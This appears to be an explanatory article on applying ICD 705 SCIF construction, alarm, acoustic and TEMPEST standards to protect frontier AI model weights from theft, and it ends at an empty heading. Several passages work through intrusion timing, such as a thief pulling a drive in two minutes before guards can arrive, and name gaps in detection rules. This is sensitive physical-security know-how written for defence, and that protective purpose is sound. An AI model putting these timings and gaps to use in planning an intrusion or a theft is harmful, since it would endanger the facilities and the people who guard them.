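# SCIF standards (ICD 705) as a physical security baseline for frontier AI model weights

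## What is a SCIF, and why is it discussed as a place for AI model weights?

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), is a room, suite or building that a United States intelligence agency has approved for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). SCI is some of the government's most closely held intelligence. The government divides it into named compartments and shows each one only to people admitted to that compartment, so a high security clearance is not enough by itself. Since 2010, a single set of rules, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and the standards issued under it, has governed how agencies and their contractors build and run SCIFs, including those aboard ships and aircraft.

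People who work on AI security now discuss ICD 705 as a physical security baseline for the weights of the most capable AI models. The government wrote ICD 705 to protect documents, conversations and classified computers. Whether it suits a data centre full of AI chips depends on what weights are, where companies keep them and who might try to steal them.

### Why one copy is enough

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until a model performs well. They hold most of what makes the model capable. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), supplies much of the vocabulary in this field.

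RAND singled out the weights for two reasons. The first is that they combine the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model requires all of those inputs, but a thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The second reason is that weights are easier to defend than other secrets, because nobody can memorise them the way an engineer can memorise an architecture, and most work with a model does not require reading them in full.

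Theft of this kind is permanent. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the loss, and the thief can easily make more copies. A company can cancel a stolen password or cut off a customer who misuses its online service, but it has no comparable way to withdraw a file that somebody else holds. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report, that such a file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" without further research. The holder can also retrain the model to remove its safety training. The stolen model becomes less valuable if the developer later builds a better one, but it still works. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral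 model in early 2024.

A round example shows how large the object is. Take a model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) and store each in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

At two bytes per parameter, also a common format, the file doubles to two terabytes. The one-trillion figure is illustrative, but it is consistent with RAND's statement that the weights of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, take up terabytes.

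RAND says this size helps the defender, because moving terabytes without permission is easier to notice or prevent than moving a short document. That is true on a network, where the example file takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, and a company can watch for such a transfer or limit the speed of the line. It is much less true for a person at the machine, because an ordinary portable drive holds a terabyte and fits in a pocket. This difference is probably the clearest argument for taking physical security seriously.

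### Where the weights sit

An AI company keeps many copies of a model's weights. During training, the weights sit in the memory of a training cluster, a large group of connected AI chips, and software regularly saves checkpoints, snapshots from which engineers can restart after a fault. The company then copies the finished weights to serving clusters, the machines that answer users' requests, often in several data centres and sometimes in buildings that belong to another firm. Backups and researchers' experiments add more copies. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the 2024 RAND report analysed five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an online interface, and installation on a customer's premises.

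In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on protecting AI laboratories from states, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way a thief could get the weights. Two of its most urgent recommendations are therefore to bring all copies onto a small number of monitored systems and to cut the number of people who may access them.

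Anyone considering a SCIF has to consolidate the copies of the weights first, because a hardened room doesn't protect a forgotten checkpoint on a server elsewhere.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How strong the room should be depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It pairs each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to withstand it. The figures below are rough upper bounds for each class.

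| Attacker class | A single operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with little money but real access | SL3 can likely stop them |
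| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing | SL4 can likely stop most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most |

The steps between levels are uneven, with the budget growing a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND also describes SL5 more cautiously, as a level that somebody could plausibly claim to meet. It estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states.

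These levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and combined their views on what each class of attacker could do. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Their answers also varied widely on physical break-ins, eavesdropping and supply chains. SCIFs are meant for these threats, so the case for using one starts from the part of RAND's analysis on which the experts agreed least.

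In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were around the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. The companies do not publish such ratings. RAND had concluded a year earlier that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers.

SCIFs are discussed for the upper security levels. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to send people as well as malicious software needs guarded and shielded buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, include such buildings in their two highest levels for protecting research secrets. The United States government already has detailed rules for these buildings and decades of practice applying them.

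### The ICD 705 documents

"ICD 705" is shorthand for a family of documents, which run from general policy down to the thickness of wallboard.

The top-level document is the directive itself, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, dated 26 May 2010. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and is only a few pages long. It requires agencies to process, store, use and discuss all SCI inside an accredited SCIF, and every SCIF to meet uniform physical and technical requirements. The documents below it set out those requirements. The main change in ODNI's amended *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* was to make the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a part of ODNI, responsible for issuing the standards.

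Two standards followed on 17 September 2010. Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 705-1, ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), covers the perimeter, access control, alarms, telephones and portable electronic devices. ICS 705-2 covers how a facility gains accreditation and how agencies share it. ODNI first issued it as *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), then issued a second version as *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016). Adamo Security, a company that builds SCIFs, reports that a further revision in March 2022 added expiry dates to some accreditations (*What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*).

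Builders work mainly from the fourth document, the Tech Spec, which is version 1.5.1 of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). It turns the standards into wall drawings, door hardware, alarm settings and checklists, and the Center revises it from time to time. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) report in a law firm's alert, *Leasing SCIF Space*, that the SCIF rules had a further large update in 2025, aimed at radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats.

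The 2010 directive, ICD 705, rescinded Director of Central Intelligence Directive 6/9, along with its manual, its annexes and three later policy memoranda that had modified it. SCIFs already existed under the older rules, and the manual, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Physical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2002), covered accreditation, shared use, personnel controls and lock combinations. One of ICD 705's declared aims was consistency. If every agency builds to the same requirements, one agency can use another's SCIF without approving it again, which ODNI calls reciprocal use. That goal shaped much of the system, but reciprocal use is of little benefit to an AI company that wants to keep a single file from being copied.

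### The harms the rules address

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec addresses three dangers. The first is compromising emanations, which are unintended signals, such as stray radio waves, that a listener outside might use to reconstruct what a computer is processing. The second is inadvertent observation and disclosure, as when a passer-by without the right access sees a screen or a document. The parent standard, ICS 705-1, adds overhearing. The third is unauthorized entry, which the Tech Spec aims to detect. ICS 705-1 goes further and requires the perimeter to be a barrier against forced, covert and surreptitious entry.

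Each of these means something different for weights than for intelligence. Stealing a trillion parameters by reading them off a monitor is impractical, since at one per second it would take more than 31,000 years. Entry matters far more, because an intruder could copy the weights to a pocket-sized drive and carry it out. An agency that discovers a break-in afterward can still treat the compartment as compromised, warn its sources and change its plans, but an AI company that discovers its weights were copied has few such remedies. For weights, detection therefore helps mainly when guards can reach the intruder before the copy leaves the site.

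The Center's list also omits attackers who log in from another country. ICS 705-1 does regulate telephones and portable devices inside a SCIF, partly because they can help an attacker reach classified systems. But these documents mainly cover the facility, and other rules largely govern the defence of the computer network inside it.

### Accredited or SCIF-grade, office or data hall

Proposals to put weights "in a SCIF" can mean several things, and two distinctions help to separate them.

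One difference between an accredited SCIF and a SCIF-grade facility is official approval. An accredited SCIF has a letter of accreditation, in which an official acting for the head of an intelligence agency states that the facility's design, construction and inspection satisfy ICD 705. The agency re-evaluates the facility at least every five years. A SCIF-grade facility follows all or part of the same specifications but has no such letter. ICD 705 applies to SCI, and weights that a company has trained for its own business are not SCI, so the directive does not require the company to seek accreditation. The company can still hire a contractor to build to the same specifications.

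A company that builds to SCIF standards without a government sponsor lacks an outside check. ICS 705-1 requires all SCIF planning to begin with sponsorship by an accrediting official, the government officer who reviews the design before construction starts and later accredits the finished facility. The Tech Spec warns that manufacturers' claims to sell products "built to SCIF standards" and ready for accreditation may be inaccurate. A company that calls its own building SCIF-grade is making a similar claim, and outsiders have no accreditation letter to check it against.

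The other distinction is whether the proposal covers researchers' offices or the data hall, the part of a data centre where the servers stand. The offices hold ideas, such as training methods, design decisions and results on a whiteboard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that it can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Soundproof walls and a ban on mobile phones address those leaks directly. The data hall holds the weights, and few people need to be there. Its main physical dangers are someone removing a drive or planting a device on a machine, and perhaps stray signals, so soundproofing does little to protect it.

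The office and the data hall are also connected, because researchers work on models from their desks. If an office computer can read the complete weights, the office needs protection as strong as the data hall's. If it can only send the model questions and receive answers, the company can concentrate its strongest physical measures on the hall. Moving the researchers to the data centre would shorten the connection, but Thiergart thought persuading them would be extremely hard.

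The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for RAND's top security level, is based on the view that frontier AI needs its own data-centre standards, which developers can update and which reduce productivity as little as possible. ICD 705 has the advantage that it already exists and builders know how to apply it. The question is therefore whether building to all or part of ICD 705 would protect a company's weights enough to justify the expense, delay and slower research, given that the most capable attackers can also come through networks, suppliers and staff.

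## How do a SCIF's walls, locks, alarms and guards stop an intruder?

A SCIF's walls and locks delay an intruder, but someone with the right tools can get through any of them. An alarm therefore has to summon guards early enough for them to arrive before the intruder finishes.

The figures below come mainly from version 1.5.1 of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec. Sources disagree about its current status. Stolley and colleagues described the 2025 update as already binding and said it included stricter requirements for access control and security camera technology. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a later account from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the Center withdrew a related planning requirement on 4 May 2026, that version 1.5.1 remains in force, and that a revised version is coming.

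### Storage modes

How strong a SCIF must be depends first on what happens to the material when nobody is using it. ODNI's ICS 705-1 distinguishes several modes. In closed storage, staff lock all SCI in containers approved by the General Services Administration (GSA). In open storage, SCI can be left out. A facility in continuous operation is staffed around the clock, every day of the week. In a secure working area, staff use SCI but never store it.

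The other main factor is security in depth, meaning outer layers of protection that are likely to detect an intruder before they reach the SCIF. One layer is enough if the accrediting official agrees. That layer can be a fenced compound with controlled gates, a building with its own entry controls, alarmed offices around the SCIF, or a base or company compound with a dedicated response force.

These two factors determine the suggested wall and the deadline for the guards. For SCIFs inside the United States, the Tech Spec gives these combinations:

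| Mode | Suggested wall | Guards must arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | Wall A | 15 minutes |
| Secure working area | Wall A | 15 minutes |
| Open storage with security in depth | Wall A | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without security in depth | Wall B or Wall C | 5 minutes |
| Continuous operation | Wall A | No separate figure (5 minutes abroad) |

The deadlines for open and closed storage follow the federal rule for Top Secret information, *§ 2001.43 Storage* (eCFR). For material in an approved container, the rule also allows alternatives to an alarm, such as an inspection every two hours by an employee with at least a Secret clearance.

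As an exception, the Tech Spec sets no forced-entry or acoustic requirement for the perimeter of a closed storage area where nobody needs to discuss SCI. The approved container presumably provides the resistance instead. A company that copied only this part of the rules could therefore call a lightly built room SCIF-grade, but the label would be accurate only while everything valuable was in a safe.

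### Which mode fits a running cluster?

No published rule specifies which mode applies to a cluster running an AI model, so this has to be inferred. Closed storage looks impossible. Cofer and Rau (2022), in the Navy planning presentation *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, explain that closed storage includes putting computer hard drives into approved containers when they are not in use. A cluster that answers users' requests day and night is always in use. Its weights are also in the memory of the AI chips, which nobody can move to a safe while they are working. Closed storage could still suit backup drives.

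That leaves open storage and continuous operation, which differ in whether people are present. ICS 705-1 defines continuous operation by staffing as well as hours, so machines running all night in an empty room would not qualify. An unattended hall seems to count as open storage. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026) includes a similar Defense Department check for areas with equipment for SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. The check requires classified computer equipment outside an authorised person's direct control to be guarded or kept in a safe, vault, secure room, open storage area or SCIF.

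Open storage is the safer assumption for a data hall, even one staffed around the clock. Continuous operation would allow a lighter wall, but in a large hall two technicians at one end may not see someone at a rack at the other end.

### Walls, floors and vaults

An intruder who has passed the outer fence or lobby reaches the perimeter wall. The Tech Spec suggests three designs for this wall, all with three layers of five-eighths-inch gypsum wallboard (plasterboard) on metal or wooden studs.

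Wall A has one layer on the outside and two on the inside, with staggered seams and sound-absorbing fill between the studs. The layers' stated purpose is rigidity and acoustic protection, and the wall would not delay a person with a saw for long.

Wall B adds expanded steel mesh with three-quarter-inch openings to the inner side of the studs. Builders weld or screw the mesh in place every six inches, so an intruder who has cut the outer wallboard still has to cut through it. Wall C uses plywood at least half an inch thick, which builders glue and screw to the studs and then cover with wallboard.

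The chapter on SCIFs outside the United States lists Walls B and C as ways to provide five minutes of protection against forced entry. The chapter on SCIFs inside the United States does not give a time. The actual delay depends on the intruder's tools, and *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2026), a non-mandatory Department of Defense design guide, covers hand tools, power tools, thermal tools and explosives separately. An existing wall of brick, concrete or cinder block can also meet the specification if it is strong enough, which may help a company whose data hall already has concrete walls.

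Builders must finish and paint the whole wall from true floor to true ceiling, including the parts nobody normally sees. According to ICS 705-1, this ensures that an entry through the wall leaves visible evidence, but such evidence mostly comes too late to protect model weights.

Floors and ceilings have to meet the same standards as the walls. This matters in data halls because many have a raised floor with cables or cooling beneath it, and a wall that stopped at the raised floor would leave a crawl space underneath. Federal regulations (eCFR) also require contractors who keep classified material in an open storage area with a raised floor or false ceiling to have procedures for ensuring the area's structural integrity.

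The strongest option is a vault. Its walls, floor and ceiling are at least eight inches of concrete, reinforced with five-eighths-inch steel rods six inches apart. Where the building cannot accommodate a concrete vault, builders can use continuously welded quarter-inch steel plates. The government also approves ready-made modular vaults. Every vault needs an approved vault door, but staff may not use that door to control daily access, so a vault in regular use needs a separate entrance vestibule.

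Open storage requires a vault in the countries where the government sees the greatest technical threat, but not inside the United States. In those countries, an agency head must also certify that open storage is essential, and cleared Americans must be present 24 hours a day. A company with a building in the United States might reasonably look to the overseas rule if it is worried about RAND's top two attacker classes, which describe state operations.

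### Doors and the people who use them

Cutting through a wall is noisy, and most intruders would rather use a door. A SCIF has only one primary door. It has a deadbolt that meets Federal Specification FF-L-2890, a combination lock that meets FF-L-2740, and an access control device such as a card reader.

The card reader admits people while the SCIF is in use, and the combination lock secures it when everyone has left. The Tech Spec prohibits using an access control system to secure an empty SCIF. The combination lock is one of the few items for which the accrediting official cannot accept an untested substitute. A Defense Department check on vaults and secure rooms, also in STIG Viewer, allows staff to leave the combination lock open during working hours only if they properly monitor and control the entrance.

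Fire and building codes require the other doors. Emergency exits have alarms that stay on day and night and sound locally when the door opens. Every pedestrian door closes by itself, and hinge pins accessible from outside must be welded or screwed in place so that nobody can lift the door off. Doors are 1¾ inches thick and either solid wood or steel-faced. Roll-up doors, which a data hall might use for server rack deliveries, must be 18-gauge steel with deadbolts on both sides.

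The Tech Spec's ideal form of access control is a person with SCI access who stands at the entrance and recognises everyone who comes in. Where continuous observation is not possible, an automated system must check two of three credentials:

- a badge or card
- a personal number of at least four random digits
- a physical characteristic, such as a fingerprint or iris

The access control system may admit an unauthorised person no more than once in 10,000 attempts and reject an authorised person no more than once in 1,000. The evidence for these rates is the manufacturer's written certificate. Anyone who lets in a colleague must check that the colleague is also authorised, because even a perfect fingerprint reader can't stop someone from walking through a door that another person holds open.

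Security staff record badges, access levels and entries. They remove access when a person leaves or transfers, and keep the record for two years afterwards. They keep records of security incidents for five years, or until the investigation ends.

Alarm technicians without full access need an escort, as do builders without full access who enter an operating SCIF during a renovation. The rules are stricter in the compartmented rooms where staff store the most sensitive material. A visitor may enter only after staff have put away everything they may not see, and a fully briefed person must watch them constantly. Staff in a data hall cannot put the model weights away before a cooling engineer arrives, so the escort would be the main protection and would have to understand the equipment well enough to notice the engineer doing something wrong.

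### Windows, ducts and pipes

The Tech Spec advises designers to avoid windows, especially on the ground floor. Any window in a SCIF must be permanently shut. If it is within 18 feet of the ground or of a platform someone could stand on, it also needs an alarm and protection against forced entry. The general federal rule on open storage, eCFR's *§ 2001.53 Open storage areas*, adds that a window doesn't need to be stronger than the wall around it, which makes sense because an intruder will choose the weaker of the two.

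An intruder could also get in through a duct. An opening larger than 96 square inches, roughly 8 by 12 inches, needs steel bars or a grille unless one side measures less than six inches. The bars are half an inch thick and welded into a grid with six-inch spacing. An access port lets inspectors check that nobody has cut the bars. Designers should also keep openings few and bring electrical power in at a single point, which is harder in a data hall with heavy cooling and power lines.

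### Alarms

The last person to leave a SCIF arms its intrusion detection system, which relies mainly on door switches and motion sensors. The switches must trigger before the door has opened by more than its own thickness. The motion sensors cover the areas an intruder could reasonably enter, including those next to walls shared with less secure space.

Testers check the motion sensors by walking four steps of about 30 inches each, at one step per second, then pausing and repeating the walk from different directions. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. A system that passes may therefore let an intruder walk about ten feet before it reacts, and sometimes further. Staff repeat the tests every six months.

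Much of the Tech Spec's chapter on alarms is about protecting the alarm system itself from attack. The control unit must be inside the SCIF. Signals to the monitoring station travel over encrypted lines, and sensor cables outside the perimeter need encryption or a sealed metal pipe. A failed sensor or an opened equipment cover sets off the alarm at once. The system also needs 24 hours of backup power. If the system fails, people with SCI access must occupy the SCIF until the system works again, or guards must watch the outside continuously.

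If an alarm system runs over an ordinary computer network, the rules also require isolation from other traffic, encryption and individual passwords. If someone can reprogram any part of the system remotely, the owner must monitor the network continuously. This is one of the few places where ICD 705's physical rules deal directly with hackers. An attacker who could switch off the sensors from abroad would make the walls much less useful, because the guards might not know to respond while the walls delayed an intruder.

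False alarms are also limited to one per 30 days in each separately controlled zone. If a zone exceeds that limit, technicians must find and repair the cause. Guards who answer a false alarm every night will eventually respond more slowly.

These protections work best when the room is empty. During working hours most of the sensors are off, and the SCIF depends on its staff to notice a stranger. A data hall with a permanent night shift might never arm its motion sensors. However, the control unit must be able to keep some sensors armed while others are off, so a company could leave the sensors on in the server aisles and switch off only those in the aisle where a technician is working. The Tech Spec doesn't require this arrangement, but it would suit a building with far more machines than people.

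### Guards

Every alarm counts as an unauthorised entry until somebody resolves it. The monitoring station, whose staff must be eligible for a Secret clearance, alerts the response force, which then has five or fifteen minutes to arrive.

Guards who respond to an alarm take "appropriate steps to safeguard the SCIF" under a written agreement until someone with SCI access takes over. That person may have up to 60 minutes to arrive, inspect the inside and reset the alarm system. Keeping the guards outside makes sense if the room contains papers they have no right to read. But a guard learns almost nothing by looking at a server rack, so a company protecting model weights should probably authorise its guards to go straight in.

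### The race between delay and response

The logic behind all these parts fits in one line:

delay left after detection > guards' response time

*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a military handbook on physical security, explains how to calculate the total delay an intruder faces. Starting from the first point of detection, designers add the time needed to get through each barrier to the time spent moving between barriers. The handbook's target is a total delay equal to the guards' response time. Some margin above that seems wise, since guards who arrive just as the thief leaves may not stop the theft.

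The time guards have to respond depends heavily on which sensor raises the first alarm. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of Defense Department building criteria, gives example times for an intruder moving from the fence to the target. Climbing the fence takes 8 to 10 seconds, breaking through the building's door, window or wall takes one to two minutes, and breaking through a hardened inner door takes another two to four. The intruder then works in the room for three minutes. With the run across open ground, the nominal total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. The next table applies the two SCIF deadlines to this example for each sensor that could raise the first alarm.

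| First alarm | Delay left | Guards in 5 minutes | Guards in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the fence | About 8½ minutes | In time | Too late |
| Contact on the outer door, as it opens | 5 to 7 minutes | Barely in time, or in time | Too late |
| Motion sensor in the target room | 3 minutes or less | Too late | Too late |

A data hall can be worse, because the thief may need very little time inside. Suppose the hall is in open storage without security in depth, so the guards arrive in five minutes. Suppose also that one drive holds a complete and readable copy of the weights, and that the thief knows which rack it is in. The times here are assumptions for illustration:

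30 seconds to reach the rack + 60 seconds to remove the drive + 30 seconds to get back out = 2 minutes

If the motion sensor gives the first alarm as the thief comes through the wall, the thief needs only two more minutes to get out, while responders need five to arrive. The thief is therefore gone three minutes before anyone gets there. Wall B may have held for five minutes before the alarm, but that delay doesn't help because nobody knew about the attack. The result can be slightly worse if the thief forces the main door instead, because the Tech Spec allows up to 30 seconds between the door opening and the alarm so that staff have time to switch the system off.

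Earlier detection changes the result. The Tech Spec allows sensors outside the perimeter if the accrediting official approves. If they detect the thief at the start of the attack on the wall, and the wall lasts the full five minutes, the sum becomes:

5 minutes at the wall + 2 minutes inside = 7 minutes, against a 5-minute response

Under the five-minute deadline, the guards now arrive with two minutes to spare. Under the 15-minute deadline, they would still arrive eight minutes too late. The rules allow the longer deadline and the lighter Wall A when a site has security in depth, meaning an outer layer of protection. Their weakness is that the Tech Spec defines this layer by the chance of detecting an intruder and sets no minimum warning time. At the ten feet per second in the Defense Department example, an intruder would need eight minutes to cross 4,800 feet of open ground, or most of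 a mile, and few sites have that much space. A company protecting weights should therefore keep the five-minute deadline even where security in depth would allow 15, or station guards in the building.

It can also slow the theft with locked racks. Encryption can leave the thief with a useless drive. Copying data takes longer than removing a drive. At an assumed one gigabyte per second, a thief who plugs in a portable drive needs about 17 minutes to copy one terabyte, which is longer than either deadline, so a drive that someone can pull out is the greater danger in a break-in.

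*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* lists, among other design decisions, whether a security system must stop intruders on the way in or on the way out. If an intruder steals a drive and cannot send the data from inside, guards can still prevent the loss by catching the thief on the way out. A fence that the guards can close, or a single road to the gate, adds minutes to the thief's journey. An intruder who comes to plant a device on a server has succeeded before leaving, so the guards must reach the server before the device is in place.

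## How does a SCIF keep sound and electronic signals in, and do they threaten weights?

A spy can sometimes learn what happens in a SCIF without entering it. Voices pass through walls and air ducts, computers give off faint radio signals, and a phone in somebody's pocket can record a meeting. ICD 705 therefore covers sound, portable devices and stray signals as well as walls and alarms.

These rules make most sense for secrets that are small, such as a sentence or a password. Model weights are so large that a slow leak would take centuries to expose them. Such leaks still matter to an AI company, mostly because they could expose its encryption keys and research ideas.

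### Soundproofing

Builders rate a SCIF's perimeter by its Sound Transmission Class (STC), which roughly corresponds to the number of decibels of sound it blocks. Every ten decibels cut the sound energy tenfold, so a wall rated 45 lets through about one part in 32,000. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec uses two ratings:

| Rating | Minimum STC | What a person outside hears | Where it applies |
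|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Group 3 | 45 | Loud speech, faintly, but not clearly enough to understand | The SCIF perimeter |
| Sound Group 4 | 50 | Loud singing, brass music or a radio at full volume, faintly or not at all | Rooms with amplified speech, such as videoconference rooms |

Walls A, B and C should all reach Sound Group 3 if builders also treat the doors and any openings. Ducts are a common weak point. Emersion Design (2026), a design firm, says a duct through the perimeter needs either a Z-shaped section or a silencer.

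To test the soundproofing with instruments, testers close every door and place a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet off the floor. They play sound as loud as raised speech and measure it at several points along the walls, doors and vents. They can also use a different scale, Noise Isolation Class, on which the pass marks are 40 and 45. The accrediting official may approve a test without instruments, in which someone presumably listens from outside.

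If a wall lets too much sound through, the owner can add denser material or use a fence to keep outsiders beyond earshot. The owner can also mask conversations with noise from speakers or vibrating devices on doors, windows, vents and shared walls. One person listens outside while another adjusts the volume until the words are unintelligible, and the setting then stays fixed. The noise source must not contain a radio receiver, and technicians must disable any recording function, because a device that can record could be used as a bug.

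These acoustic measures are meant to stop people from overhearing by accident, and the Tech Spec explicitly excludes deliberate technical interception from its acoustic chapter. Agencies check for hidden microphones in separate inspections, called technical surveillance countermeasures. Sound Group 3 offices therefore protect a company from a passer-by in the corridor, but not necessarily from a foreign intelligence service with listening equipment.

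### Phones, drives and cables

The Tech Spec sorts portable electronic devices by what they can record or transmit:

- Low-risk devices can do neither. Examples are calculators and receive-only radios.
- Medium-risk devices have recording or transmitting features that somebody can physically disable. Examples are tablets and voice-only mobile phones.
- High-risk devices need more complex measures, or no available measure makes them safe enough. They include smartphones, cameras, audio recorders and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

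Only low-risk devices may enter a SCIF, though an agency can admit medium- and high-risk devices after reducing their risk to low. A high-risk device must also belong to the government or a contractor and serve official business. In practice, a visitor's smartphone stays outside. Medical devices go through a separate review. People who bring in an approved medium- or high-risk device must agree that the government may seize and examine it. If they take a device abroad and leave it unattended, it can never come back into a SCIF. One agency's decision to admit recording devices doesn't bind other agencies, which is an exception to the general aim of reciprocal use.

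The Tech Spec's list of restricted technologies includes data storage devices, memory sticks and anything with a USB connection. These restrictions are the most important part of this chapter for model weights, because keeping portable drives out of the data hall addresses a direct route for theft.

The rule works only if somebody enforces it. The Tech Spec suggests electronic equipment for detecting mobile phones and other transmitters, but this equipment would miss a memory stick, which transmits nothing. The Tech Spec also suggests that each SCIF's operating procedures cover inspections of people and packages. A company would need those inspections at the exit, and should probably also disable the servers' USB ports.

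The Tech Spec's chapter on fixed equipment treats any desk phone that specialists have not cleared as able to pass on sound from the room even when hung up, so SCIFs use approved models. Staff must also account for every cable that enters and label its exact use. They remove unused metal wires where possible, or strip, bundle and ground them. They disconnect and cap unused optical fibres.

Labelling every cable in a data hall would be tedious, but it would protect weights more than soundproofing would. An unrecorded fibre running at ten gigabits per second could carry a one-terabyte model out in just over 13 minutes.

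### Stray signals and TEMPEST

Computers switch electric currents, and the changing currents send out weak electromagnetic waves whose pattern depends partly on the data. Cables can act as antennas, and power lines and metal pipes can pick up a signal and carry it out of the building. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these signals.

Distance is the simplest protection. In open space, doubling the distance from the source cuts a radio signal's power to a quarter. TEMPEST specialists therefore look at the "inspectable space" around the equipment, the area where the government has the legal authority to find and remove a listening device, or where interception would not be practical. The same SCIF may need a lot of shielding in a shared office building but none in the middle of a large guarded site.

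A certified TEMPEST technical authority, a government employee with specialist training, reviews the construction plans, determines whether the site needs countermeasures and recommends them to the accrediting official. Under version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec, builders install radio-frequency shielding when the authority directs it.

ODNI's TEMPEST checklist for SCIFs covers the route of every metal conductor that leaves the area, including telephone lines, alarm wires, pipes and air ducts. If the government doesn't control the whole building, the checklist also covers who occupies the rest of the floor and the floors above and below, and whether any of those occupants are foreign nationals.

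STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department check, also takes location into account. It applies TEMPEST considerations to all sites outside the continental United States but only to selected sites within it, so a data centre in Virginia or Texas would not automatically need shielding, even under the government's rules. A company without a government sponsor would also have to find someone else to make the assessment.

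One standard precaution is to separate "red" lines from "black" lines. NAVFAC (2024), the Navy's facilities engineering command, defines red lines as those carrying unencrypted classified information and black lines as those carrying only unclassified or encrypted information. A red cable's signal can leak onto a black cable beside it, which then carries the signal out through the wall. Installers prevent this with distance, shielding and grounding. The government's installation guidance, *NSTISSAM TEMPEST2/95* (2000), also has sections on red cables and separation in vehicles, aircraft and ships.

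By analogy, model weights would be black while they are stored encrypted on a drive or travel over an encrypted line. They would become red when a chip decrypts them to run the model.

A presentation by SAME (2024), the Society of American Military Engineers, lists the other common measures. Each one closes a different path:

- Shielding foil in the walls forms a conductive layer that blocks radio waves. In the Tech Spec's Wall C, it goes between the plywood and the wallboard.
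- Radio-frequency doors continue that layer across the doorway.
- Waveguides are metal openings that let air through but are too narrow for the radio waves they are designed to block.
- Power filters pass the electricity supply but block faster signals on the same wires.
- Dielectric breaks are non-conducting sections in metal pipes, which stop a signal from travelling along the pipe.

A data hall needs far more power and cooling than an office, so it has many more openings to treat. One alternative, included in the SL5 Standard, is to shield the racks instead of the whole room.

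### The reported 2025 revision

It is unclear whether the government now requires shielding in every SCIF. Stolley and colleagues called the 2025 update the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years. By their account, SCIFs must now have radio-frequency shielding in their walls, ceilings and doors. They also listed required TEMPEST measures, including shielded cables, power-line filters and honeycomb steel panels on all sides. They expected that many existing SCIFs, and possibly most, would have to be completely rebuilt.

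These claims rest on secondary reports. The lawyers' alert does not link to any official text. Davis Construction's *ICD 705 SCIF Compliance*, a builder's web page, also mentions updated shielding and accreditation criteria for 2025 to 2027 without citing an official source. The newest Tech Spec available for comparison is version 1.5.1 from July 2021, which leaves shielding decisions to the TEMPEST authority.

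Some of the alert's details are also doubtful. It dates ICD 705 to 2008, two years before ODNI issued it. It describes TEMPEST as a new set of countermeasures, but the change history in version 1.5 of the Tech Spec, on ODNI's website, records 2012 edits to a TEMPEST checklist.

Emersion Design wrote in May 2026 that TEMPEST shielding "may or may not be" a requirement, depending on what the client does in the SCIF. An earlier trade article, In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, took much the same position. Emersion's statement suggests that shielding did not become a universal requirement in 2025, since a design firm would probably have known about the change.

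Cushman & Wakefield later reported that a revision is still to come, so the confusion may have arisen because agencies told contractors to prepare for requirements that the government had not yet finalised. A company designing a building now would be sensible to leave room for shielding, because adding it later can mean rebuilding the walls.

### How much could leak out?

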